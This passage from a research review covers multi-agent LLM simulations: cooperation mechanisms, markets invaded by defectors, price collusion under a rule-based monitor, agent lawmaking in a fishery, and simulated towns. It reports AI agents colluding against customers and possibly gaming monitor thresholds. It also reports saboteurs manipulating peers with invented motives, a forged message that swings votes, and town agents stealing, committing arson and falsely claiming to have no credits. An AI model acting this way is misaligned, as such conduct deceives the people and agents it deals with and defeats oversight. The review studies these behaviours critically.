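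Contracts, which scored 0.80, attached payments to actions. The models again proposed terms and voted, and a contract took effect only if every player accepted it. The software then made the payments automatically. The gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation alone, while Claude averaged 0.56 because it sometimes agreed to terms or actions that others exploited.

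*CoopEval* also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned most. Without a mechanism, the score fell to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99, as users abandoned the models that handled the mechanism badly. This is encouraging for markets in which owners copy successful agents, but the simulation included only the original six set-ups, so no owner could enter an agent built to exploit the others.

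### A market that defectors enter

Ng and Shen tested similar mechanisms in a market, where agents had to find partners, agree on terms and deliver. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods. Producing a unit lowered an agent's utility, the simulation's measure of income, by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other goods raised it by 3. An agent that made two units, swapped them for two units of other goods and consumed those gained 4, while an agent that didn't trade gained nothing. A fifth of all stocks spoiled each round, which discouraged hoarding.

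Each agent could trade with seven to nine neighbors. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it or defect by taking the goods and sending nothing back. The prompts instructed the agents to maximize their own utility and stated that they owed the others nothing. After round 50, Ng and Shen added four "trolls", programs that defected in every trade. They added four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, bringing the total to 16 of the 34 traders, or 47 percent.

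They ran this schedule for 200 rounds under eight conditions. The totals below give the average honest agent's utility, added up over the rounds.

| Condition | What it added to free communication | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral party completes a trade if both sides ask it to | 359 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop and add partners, guided by public scores | 339 | 1,352 |
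| Governance | A monitor warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed promises, with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | A public score for each agent | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | Victims can pay to file a complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Under mediation, agents first voted on how the mediator should behave. If both sides of a trade then delegated to it, the mediator exchanged the goods simultaneously, so neither side could cheat. About 58 percent of trades were made through the mediator, and Ng and Shen recorded no defections in the rest. Honest agents earned more in the last 50 rounds (407) than in the first 50 (359), even though nearly half the traders were trolls by then. With communication alone, their income fell from 318 to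 283.

Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. Their design favors that conclusion because the trolls would have defected whatever the penalty, so fines and punishments could hurt them but not deter them. Mediation protects a trader from any partner, including one that ignores incentives. But mediation also led in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls arrived, so the trolls cannot explain its whole advantage.

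The reputation score had a different weakness, which was that new arrivals got the full trust that established traders had earned. Every agent started with a perfect 1.0, and each trade replaced a tenth of the old score with the latest result, 1 for a success and 0 for a defection. A troll still had 0.9 after its first defection and fell below 0.5 only after seven in a row. This is the reverse of Friedman and Resnick's dues for newcomers. Results were much better when agents had scores and could also change their trading partners.

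The governance condition used four fixed tests, such as whether an agent had defected in more than 40 percent of its recent trades or had repeatedly cheated the same partner. An agent that failed a test received a warning, then rising fines, then a three-round suspension. One test flagged agents that completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, so an honest trader that nobody wanted to deal with could also have been penalized. Incomes were more equal under governance than under any of the other seven conditions, but the average income was 17 percent lower than under mediation.

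### Why the court and paid punishment did badly

A victim who went to court paid a fee of 1. If the court, which checked a public ledger of trades, found the accused guilty, the accused paid 5 and the victim received 3. If the complaint failed, the person who filed it paid a further fine of 2. A victim with a chance p of winning could therefore expect

p(3 − 1) − (1 − p)(1 + 2) = 5p − 3

This is positive only if p exceeds 0.6. Without the fine for failed complaints, p would only need to exceed one third. Since the ledger recorded defections, a real victim should have been fairly confident of winning, but it could gain at most 2. The award did not grow with the loss, so an agent cheated out of ten units received no more than an agent cheated out of one.

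According to Ng and Shen, the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints, so the court rarely punished defectors. They attribute the failure of paid punishment to agents leaving others to pay for it, the second-order dilemma that theory predicts. These explanations account for weak enforcement but not for the size of the losses. An unused court should have little effect on earnings. Yet in the first 50 rounds, with no trolls present, honest agents earned 35 percent less with a court than with communication alone, and 41 percent less with paid punishment. The extra options may have distracted agents from trading, or agents may have spent heavily on punishing one another. Each unit spent on punishment reduced the group's utility by four units, one from the punisher and three from the target.

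Chance may also have affected the results, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. In a later test, they replaced the programmed trolls with AI saboteurs that had a basic prompt to cause harm, and honest agents' utility rose by 14 percent. Ng and Shen think the saboteurs gave the market extra trade, but ordinary variation between runs could produce the same rise. If results vary that much, mediation's 15 percent lead over network rewiring might disappear in a second run. Its 83 percent lead over the court is much harder to explain by chance.

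### True records and invented motives

Ng and Shen rewrote the saboteurs' prompt six times to look for weaknesses in mediation. General lies did little damage because honest agents compared them with the ledger. The most effective saboteurs started from a real trade that the victim could look up, then added a claim about motives that it could not check. For example, a saboteur might cite a swap between a trader and its regular partner, then tell the trader that the partner had been saving better terms for someone else.

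This attack cut honest agents' utility by 13.3 percent, from 1,556 to 1,350. In the 50 rounds after the first saboteurs arrived, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The saboteurs sent 1,099 private messages, but they also made 766 attractive offers that they never meant to honor, so the messages may not account for the whole decline. Each attack was run only once, and the 13.3 percent drop is about as large as the unexplained rise under the first prompt.

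Even so, the attack exposes a limit of public records. A ledger can disprove a false accusation that an agent kept a buyer's money, but it can't disprove an accusation that the agent plans to do so next month, and its true entries make that second accusation more believable. Mediation limited the damage because it let two agents that suspected each other still trade safely.

### Why contracts worked in one study and not the other

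Mediation did well in both *CoopEval* and Ng and Shen's market. Contracts, which took rather different forms in the two studies, came first in *CoopEval* but did worse than communication alone in the market.

| | *CoopEval* | Ng and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| What a contract did | Attached automatic payments to each action | Charged a trader 6 for failing to deliver |
| When agents agreed to it | Once, before a single game | Separately for each trade |
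| What happened without it | Almost everyone defected | Agents traded repeatedly with partners they knew |
| Models | Six set-ups from four companies | DeepSeek-V3 only |
| Result with contracts | 0.80, against 0.07 without a mechanism | 1,130, against 1,209 with communication only |

In the public goods game in *CoopEval*, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good for each player as defecting, whatever the others did. Once the players had accepted such a contract, they no longer had a reason to defect.

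More could go wrong with a contract in the market. Agents proposed 4,817 contracts and rejected or ignored 30 percent of them. Of the 3,330 that came due, traders breached 708 (21 percent). The penalty for a breach was the same whatever the size of the order, so it protected large orders less. The contract process also slowed trading. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication alone.

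The biggest difference may be what an agent gave up by refusing a contract. A *CoopEval* player that refused could expect its partner to defect. A trader in the market could go back to a neighbor that had delivered many times before, where a contract added work but not much safety. For the café and the roaster, this suggests that a contract is worth more on the first order than on the fiftieth. Neither study tested that directly, and the difference between the models could also explain part of the gap.

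### When cooperation harms outsiders

In all of these experiments, cooperation benefited the group and did not harm outsiders, but sellers who cooperate can harm their customers. In a second paper titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied this in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two AI-run firms sold two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival.

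The experiment builds on one by Lin and colleagues from 2024. Each product's price was 100 minus half the total output, and each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete in both products, each product sells for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. In the 2024 runs, firms moved toward this division without exchanging any messages. Learning programs that set prices instead of quantities have also settled on prices above the competitive level.

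Pierucci and colleagues had argued that an agent's surroundings should make compliance benefit the agent, whatever its goals. The experiment applied this idea through a governance graph, a public file that listed every status a firm could have and every permitted move between them. A firm began as active and could move to warned, fined and suspended, with routes back to good standing. Each round, a monitor that ran on ordinary code instead of an AI model checked the firms' output against fixed thresholds. It checked for firms that changed output together, kept their output unusually similar, specialized in one product or dominated a product. A second program, the controller, applied only the penalties listed in the file and recorded each step in a log that allowed additions but no changes.

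Fines started at 35 percent of a round's profit, then rose to 75 and 100 percent, and a suspended firm could not produce anything. By Lin and colleagues' figures, each firm gains an extra 356 per round from dividing the market, and the lowest fine is 630. To meet Becker's condition, the institution must fine at least 57 percent of the offending rounds at the lowest rate, or 20 percent at the highest.

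Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this institution with two alternatives. In one, firms had no rules. In the other, their prompts included a rule that prohibited collusion and said that someone might monitor their decisions, but firms were never penalized for breaking it. The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the others, in 90 runs per condition.

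| | No rules | Written rule only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The institution reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written rule made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it (3.60 against 2.93). The institution's list of penalties was rarely enough by itself. The institution had to act in 81 of the 90 governed runs, and it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Enforcement seems to have worked largely by correcting firms after they had begun to divide the market.

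The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because governed firms also received a notice every round with their status, their rival's status and advice to diversify across products. That advice matters because the collusion score measures specialization and concentration. Two firms that each made equal amounts of both products, but too little of either, could keep prices high and still score well. The monitor tested for firms whose output stayed too similar, but the score didn't include that test. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

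The two experiments also differ in whether the agents would want the rules. Traders in Ng and Shen's market had good reason to vote for a mediator, because it raised their incomes. The Cournot firms earned 16 percent less under the governance graph than with no rules, so they would have had good reason to vote against it. A group of agents can be expected to adopt rules that protect its members from one another, but rules that protect its customers probably have to come from outside the group.

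### What one owner's short games cannot show

The games also leave out much of the difficulty of governing agents with different owners. The software in Ng and Shen's market recorded deliveries correctly, mediated for free and could not be bribed. Real traders would have to find an equally reliable mediator, pay it and agree on what counts as delivery. The software could also swap two simulated goods at the same instant, which is impossible when, for example, coffee arrives three weeks after payment.

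The experiments were also short. GovSim lasted 12 simulated months, and a repeated game in *CoopEval* lasted five rounds on average. Ng and Shen's 200 rounds were long enough for agents to learn whom to avoid, but not for an owner to respond to losses by changing the agent. The models may also have recognized the simpler games. *CoopEval*'s models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it appears so often in their training text. They would not have that advantage in an unfamiliar dispute over an invoice.

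The trolls in Ng and Shen's market kept the same names throughout, so honest traders could learn to avoid them. A troll that changed its name every ten rounds would have started over each time with a clean history and, in the reputation condition, a perfect score.

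## Simulated societies in which agents make their own laws

In the games and markets described so far, researchers wrote the rules or gave the agents a few mechanisms to choose from. Two simulations from 2026 let agents write their own laws. One is a small fishery in which every law is a computer program that takes effect automatically. The other is a set of towns where agents could vote on almost anything but nobody enforced the rules against crime.

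AI models have little trouble drafting laws. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had models write a constitution for AI agents, and they produced rules on copying agents, on self-modification and on consent to changes in an agent's own parameters. It is harder to get agents to pass a law that disadvantages them, or to get a law to change what they do.

### A fishery whose laws are programs

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm of Meta, extends the GovSim fishery. There are still five agents, up to 12 rounds and fish that double after each round, but the lake's capacity can now change. The stock follows

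Sₜ₊₁ = min(Cₜ₊₁, 2 × max(0, Sₜ − Hₜ))

where Sₜ is the stock at the start of round t, Hₜ is the agents' total catch and Cₜ₊₁ is the most fish the lake can hold in the next round. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. If it catches less, it uses its savings, and if those run out it starves and leaves the game for good.

After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose one law written as Python code. A law can limit catches, fine agents that exceed the limit, move savings between members and a common treasury, or remove a member. A checker runs each proposed law on a copy of the fishery and rejects any that break the game's rules, for instance by creating fish out of nothing. The agent that proposed a rejected law has two chances to repair it. Voters see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs every round until the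 agents repeal or amend it.

This means no agent has to sacrifice anything to punish others, because the software enforces every law. Earlier lawmaking simulations left out part of this process. Rehm notes that in one of them nobody carried out the rules that agents voted for, while AgentCity, a proposed constitution for agent economies, reported no completed evaluation.

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each model five times in each condition. A run counted as a success if the fishery lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Deliberate removal did not count as starvation, so a group that exiled four members and kept one alive could still succeed.

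In the easiest version, the lake keeps its original yield of 50 units per round, and the agents need only 35. Lawmaking raised the number of successful runs from 21 of 40 (52.5 percent) to 30 (75 percent). Rehm paired runs that had the same model and random seed, and found that lawmaking turned 12 failures into successes and 3 successes into failures. If lawmaking had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5 percent of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance, and correcting for this raises p to .211. The benefit is therefore plausible but unproven. It also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

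### When the lake cannot feed everyone

In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls from 100 to 56 over the first few rounds. A lake of 56 can yield 28 units per round, because the remaining 28 double back to 56. Each agent needs 7 units per round, so this feeds four agents but not all five, who need 35. If all five keep eating, 21 units remain after the first round and double to 42. After the second round, 7 remain and double to 14, which is enough for two agents. To avoid starvation, the group has to remove a member in time or find food outside the lake.

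Lawmaking barely helped. One run in 40 (2.5 percent) succeeded with it, and none succeeded without it. In an intermediate version, where careful saving was just enough to get all five through, the success rate was 5 percent with or without lawmaking.

The agents proposed 2,171 valid laws across the three versions and enacted 531. They considered removing members, but almost never enacted a removal once the ballot named the agent to be removed.

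| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would happen only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Self-interest explains part of this. When the preview showed that a removal law would remove its own author, the author voted for it 19 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when it would remove only others. But many of the laws were also harsher than necessary. In the harshest version, removing one agent would have been enough, yet 91 of the 118 laws that named victims would have removed two or more. The agents they would have spared voted for them only 18 percent of the time.

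Only one of those 91 laws passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The code had a comment describing a "fair lottery", but the program ranked agents by how long they had been active. One agent survived to the end, and this was the only one of the 40 runs that succeeded.

Rehm then changed one feature of the harshest version at a time.

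| Change | Successful runs out of 40 | How the groups succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (2.5%) | Removed four members |
| Extended reasoning | 11 (27.5%) | Removed members in all 11 |
| Treasury stocked with 100 units | 11 (27.5%) | Kept all five members in 10 |
| One agent enacts laws without a vote | 6 (15%) | Varied; the ruler enacted every removal law |

Agents with extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, enacted 47 of 156 removal laws, compared with 5 of 147 for agents without it. Reasoning therefore helped here, unlike in the public goods game, but the solutions were still drastic. In the 15 runs where any agent lasted all 12 rounds, an average of 2.2 agents remained, although the lake could feed four.

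The treasury worked by making removal unnecessary. Five agents fall short by 7 units per round, so 100 units from the treasury can cover the shortfall for 14 rounds. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the money, and some made mistakes. One Mistral Small 4 group enacted payments to poor members but forgot to deduct them from the treasury. The law passed its test because no member was poor at the time, but the game cancelled the payments whenever a member was poor.

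A single ruler did less well, and its improvement over ordinary voting could be due to chance (p = .062). Abolishing the vote should have helped more if voting had been the only obstacle. But rulers also passed slightly fewer laws than voting groups, so the comparison can't separate the effect of concentrating power from the effect of passing fewer laws. All six successes came from two of the eight models.

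Acting early may also matter. Nobody starved in the seven runs where the first removal came in the first three rounds, but only one of the six runs where it came in round six or later succeeded. Groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

### What the voters saw

Agents passed removal laws more readily when the removal would happen in the future, so Rehm tested whether timing itself changed their votes. He used a law that a Mistral Small 4 group had passed. The law cut catches once the fish stock fell to a set level and removed any agent that then could not meet its needs. Rehm could change that level so that the same law would remove someone immediately or only in a future crisis.

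The share of votes in favor rose from 8.3 percent when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim to 54.7 percent when the removal was deferred and the ballot named nobody. These are shares of individual votes, although Rehm's summary describes them as how often the law "passes".

Two things differ between those ballots, so a second experiment varied them separately.

| Votes in favor | Ballot names the victim | Ballot names nobody |
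|---|---|---|
| Removal happens immediately | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal happens in a future crisis | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Timing had the larger effect, but it changes the risk of removal as well as how the law is presented. A law that removes someone only if the stock falls to 10 units may never remove anyone. In the actual games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim, but only 24 of the 66 deferred ones. An agent that accepts the deferred law and rejects the immediate one could be weighing two different risks correctly.

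The effect of names is harder to justify, because every ballot listed each agent's catch and savings, and a careful voter could have worked out whom the law would remove. Yet when no names were given, many agents apparently voted for their own removal without noticing. When a deferred law would remove the voter itself, naming the voter cut support from 53.8 percent to 15.3 percent. When it would remove another agent, naming that agent cut support only from 56.1 percent to 50.6 percent.

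The agents knew that the law would remove somebody. In the first experiment, two-thirds of the reasons they gave for their votes on the deferred law mentioned the removal, rising to 80 percent when the ballot showed the program itself instead of a summary. Showing the program also made agents warier of both laws. Support for the deferred law halved, from 74 percent to 35 percent, and support for the immediate law fell by two-thirds, from 12 percent to 4 percent, so a gap between them remained.

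One argument for voting without names is that members who do not know whom a rule will affect have less reason to rig it, and some human constitutions forbid laws that punish a named person. But an agent can hardly consent to a risk it has overlooked. In one game, a group running Qwen 3.5 122B voted 5–0 for a law whose preview showed all five members staying active. Two rounds later the law removed four of them. The preview was accurate at the time of the vote, but it didn't cover the conditions in which the law would matter. Since the laws are programs, a checker could also run each one on an imagined crisis and show each voter how the law would affect that voter.

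Consent also depends on the prompt. In another test, Rehm used a simpler law that removed one named agent, and added a short note to some ballots. In the harshest version, agents accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time with no note, 91 percent with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 percent with a note telling them to put their own survival first. The duty note also endorsed removal and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so it tested more than a sense of duty. Even so, an owner who can write such a note largely decides the vote. If the five agents had rival owners, each owner would have reason to tell their agent to prioritize its own survival.

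Procedure affected agents' votes more than harm did. Support for removing another agent fell by 10 percentage points when a note said that the agent would not survive. It fell by 28 points when a note required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided. Writing such requirements into a group's basic rules may therefore give the group some protection, even if its members care little about the victim.

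False information could persuade a cautious voter to support removal. Rehm searched for a message that would change the votes of one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, and found that a forged official correction did so. It falsely claimed that food was running out, that the victim had agreed to leave and that the victim would receive support afterwards. Votes for removal rose from 3 in 40 to 37 in 40.

A vote among copies of one model also adds less than a vote among different voters. In the first ballot experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the deferred law on all 60 of its ballots and never supported the immediate, named version, while GPT-5.4 Nano supported the deferred law on only one of 60 ballots. When all the voters are copies of one model, the choice of model and ballot can determine the result in advance.

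### Five towns without enforcement

In the fishery, passing a law was enough to make it effective, but *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes towns where the basic prohibitions were not automatically effective. Each town had ten agents with different roles, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and ran for 15 simulated days. The agents read real news and weather reports, kept diaries and remembered their relationships with one another.

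The agents also had to stay alive. An agent's energy drained constantly, and it died if its energy reached zero. Recharging required credits, and each agent started with three. It could earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who voted on which of them deserved a grant.

The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could add to them at the town hall, where a proposal needed the support of 70 percent of the agents. The proposer counted as a vote in favor, so a proposal in a town of ten needed six more. An AI administrator carried out approved proposals, which could amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent. Victims of crime could file complaints at the police station, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), who later rebuilt the town with enforced rules, report in *Guardrails Between Agents* that complaints had no effect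 in the original.

Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four models. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favor; 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate voting with some dissent; 12 new articles |
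| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most votes, with only about 55% in favor; 15 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within 4 days | 183 | A few proposals; no new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | Proposals but no votes; no new articles |

Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town, not 352, and neither account explains the difference.

The agents in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns seem to have died mainly because they failed to look after themselves, rather than because of crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the released logs and concluded that agents appear to have died from lack of energy, some while still holding credits they could have spent on recharging. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, mentions the Grok town's 180 crimes alongside its extinction, but nobody died in the Gemini town, which had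 almost four times as many crimes, and the GPT-5-mini town lost all its agents despite having only two crimes.

The Gemini town is more informative about law. Its agents debated, voted and added 12 articles to their constitution, but breaking the rules had no consequences, and crime rose steadily for all 15 days.

### Whether the Claude town deliberated

For their study, Akkil and colleagues defined 55 to 85 percent of votes in favor as healthy and said that anything higher suggests members approve proposals as a formality. In the Claude town, 98 percent of votes were in favor. Akkil and colleagues nevertheless describe the town as having "stable deliberative governance" and suggest that the large number of votes shows active engagement. In its own account, Emergence AI calls the same record a "rubber-stamp dynamic".

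The voting procedure inflates the 98 percent figure. A proposal passed automatically once it had six votes besides the proposer's, and agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal. Voting apparently stopped at about the point when a proposal had enough support to pass, which would leave up to three agents per law with no recorded opinion. The figure therefore covers only the agents that voted first, and the others may have agreed, disagreed or not read the proposal.

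The number of votes is also weak evidence of deliberation, because the constitution made voting a duty. The prompt told agents to weigh each proposal and not simply vote for everything, but it also told them that getting their own proposals accepted would raise their "Influence", one of four needs they had to maintain. Vote trading does not explain the agreement, since Akkil and colleagues checked offers against the towns' records and confirmed only two traded votes, neither in the Claude town.

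Proposals that lost, or that changed after criticism, would be better evidence, but by the second day every proposal in the town had passed. The agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, a system of reputation scores and a requirement that public research claims be testable.

However, voters risked little by approving most of the laws, so even a careful voter might have supported them. In Rehm's fishery, where a law could cut a voter's income or remove it, groups running the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 enacted only 17 percent of their proposals. The rate was low partly because up to five proposals competed in each round. Still, the comparison makes it doubtful that Claude models approve every proposal they are given, and suggests that little was at stake in most of the town's votes.

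The town was also less orderly than its crime count suggests. Claude agents said they had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent them one, when the town's ledger showed that they did have credits. Akkil and colleagues verified 18 such messages, more than in any other town, but there were far fewer separate episodes because agents repeated the same plea to several others. The rules prohibited deception, but the agents were not penalized.

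The voting record looks more like rubber-stamping than deliberation. It is also weak evidence of whether the town's laws could have held up against offenders, because no Claude agent stole, punched anyone or burned a building.

### An expulsion and a missing newcomer

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues counted. ThePrint, citing *The Guardian*, reports that other agents were concerned enough to draft an "agent removal act", and that Mira voted for its own deletion under it. According to Emergence AI, Mira's vote was decisive.

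The company presents this as an agent choosing to end its own existence. As an example of governance, it is encouraging that the agents wrote a law against a serious offender and used it, which no other town did. But if Mira's vote was decisive, the law worked only because the offender agreed. A 70 percent threshold protects members from hasty expulsion, but in a small group it also lets an offender and a few friends block any action against them.

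The survivors in the mixed town also tried to replace the agents that had died. They passed a proposal to create an agent called Lux, and the town hall marked it as implemented. They then adopted a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared. A decision in the town could be recorded as having taken effect when nothing had happened, whereas enacted laws in the fishery ran whether or not anyone remembered them.

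### The same models in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues could use the mixed town to compare how each model behaved among copies of itself and among other models. They measured crimes as a share of all actions.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

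Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" to mean that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

For Claude, that conclusion rests on three crimes by one agent. Kade, whose role was to take risks that others avoided, committed no crimes in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. This looks more like retaliation than learning, and one would expect retaliation where complaints to the police have no effect. Kade's clean record in the Claude town could also be luck. It committed its three crimes in 4,122 actions, and at that rate it would have committed only about one in the 1,826 actions it took in the Claude town. However, none of the other nine Claude agents there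 committed a crime either.

The change in Grok is much larger, and retaliation could explain it. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor immediately hit back. Threats and theft followed within 90 minutes. When every agent retaliates, one punch can start a long chain of crimes, which calmer neighbors would break.

But the comparison also changes the roles. Grok played all ten characters in its own town but only three in the mixed one, and Anchor was not among those three. Anchor's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with Grok agents, Anchor committed 90 percent of the crimes in one of their studies. Some of Grok's improvement in the mixed town may therefore be because it no longer played Anchor. The role cannot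 explain everything, since the Gemini agent that played Anchor in the mixed town committed only three crimes. A fair test would keep the roles fixed, change the model behind one agent at a time, and repeat each version often enough to measure how much the results vary by chance.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that the mixed town's crime wave may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes, since by the company's own account crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

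Despite these objections, the practical recommendation still holds. Akkil and colleagues argue that a model's behavior in isolation, or among copies of itself, is not enough to certify it for work alongside other companies' models. An owner whose agent will deal with strangers needs to know how it responds to being robbed, and a test in the peaceful Claude town would not have shown this about Kade, even if Kade only retaliated.

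### How much weight the towns can bear

Published accounts disagree about how many times each town ran. Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that there was one run per model, or five in all. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times and chose one representative run per town to report, and their company's account agrees. Akkil and colleagues add that exact numbers varied between runs but each town's overall character stayed the same.

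That is better than a single run, but Akkil and colleagues give no results for the other runs and released logs only for the representative ones, so nobody else can tell how much the towns varied. The variation could be large. Three runs of the rebuilt Grok town, with identical rules and no enforcement, produced between 0 and 33 crimes. Akkil and colleagues caution against ranking the models on this evidence.

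They also chose cheaper models, such as the "Flash" and "mini" versions, because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. The Grok model has since been retired. Rehm's fishery also used mostly small models, and the same models did much better in the harshest version once they could reason at length. We may therefore learn little about stronger agents from either study.

The company also has an interest in the findings. It builds agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses, according to the news site Verdict, and it concludes from the towns that AI needs formally verified safety controls. It has published its prompts and logs but not the software that ran the towns. Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked for that software in October 2026 and had received no reply when they finished their paper a month later.

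The most serious doubt is whether the agents were role-playing. The prompts cast each agent as a character in "an agent civilization" and urged it to act instead of talking. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain Influence, then added that violence was criminal. The arson tool's description read "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that burned down the library may have been doing what it thought its role called for. These results may not apply to a purchasing agent, which has no such character to play and no such tool.

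The script was the same for every model, so the towns show that models respond to it differently, but not which of those differences would remain in ordinary work. Claude's clean record is open to the same doubt as Grok's violent one, since a model that recognizes the scenario as a staged moral test can choose to behave well in it.

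## How larger groups of agents agree, copy one another and clash

The simulated fisheries and towns had at most ten agents, few enough to vote on every rule. A marketplace could have thousands. People in groups that large settle many rules without a vote, by doing what most others do, and AI agents often do the same. This can help them adopt a shared rule quickly, but it can also lead them to copy one another's mistakes.

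### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, studied this habit using a choice between two meaningless opinions, labelled with letters such as "k" and "z". Half the agents began with each opinion. A program picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current opinion and asked which it wanted to support. The agents remembered nothing from earlier turns, got no reward for agreeing and had no instruction to agree. Meaningful labels would have biased the agents' choices, since models offered "yes" and "no" in the preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), strongly preferred "yes".

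Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, so that m is 0.2. With a β of 1, an agent joins them 60 percent of the time, which leaves the split about where it was. With a β of 3, it joins them 77 percent of the time, and the majority grows. Physicists use the same formula for atoms lining up in a magnet.

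Unanimity needs a stronger force. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent strays with a probability of roughly e^(−2β), so a group of N agents will have about N × e^(−2β) strays at any time. That number falls below one only if

β > ½ ln N

The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In groups of 50, where each agent chose ten times on average, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

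### The size at which agreement fails

The threshold rises as a group grows, and in most of these models the majority force also weakened. Once a group is so large that the force falls below the threshold, the expected time to agree grows exponentially, so in practice the group stays divided.

| Model | Largest group that could be expected to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
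| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000, the largest size tested |

In one simulation of 150 Llama 3 70B agents, any group that failed to agree split in two, until the groups were small enough to stay together. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

Poor counting does not explain these limits. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended not to join the majority, even though it could identify it. When De Marzo and colleagues asked which of two letters was more common in a nearly balanced list of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o.

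De Marzo and colleagues compare the limits with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 relationships that a person can supposedly maintain. The comparison is weak because people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, while these agents only read a list of choices (ScienceAlert, *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, 2026).

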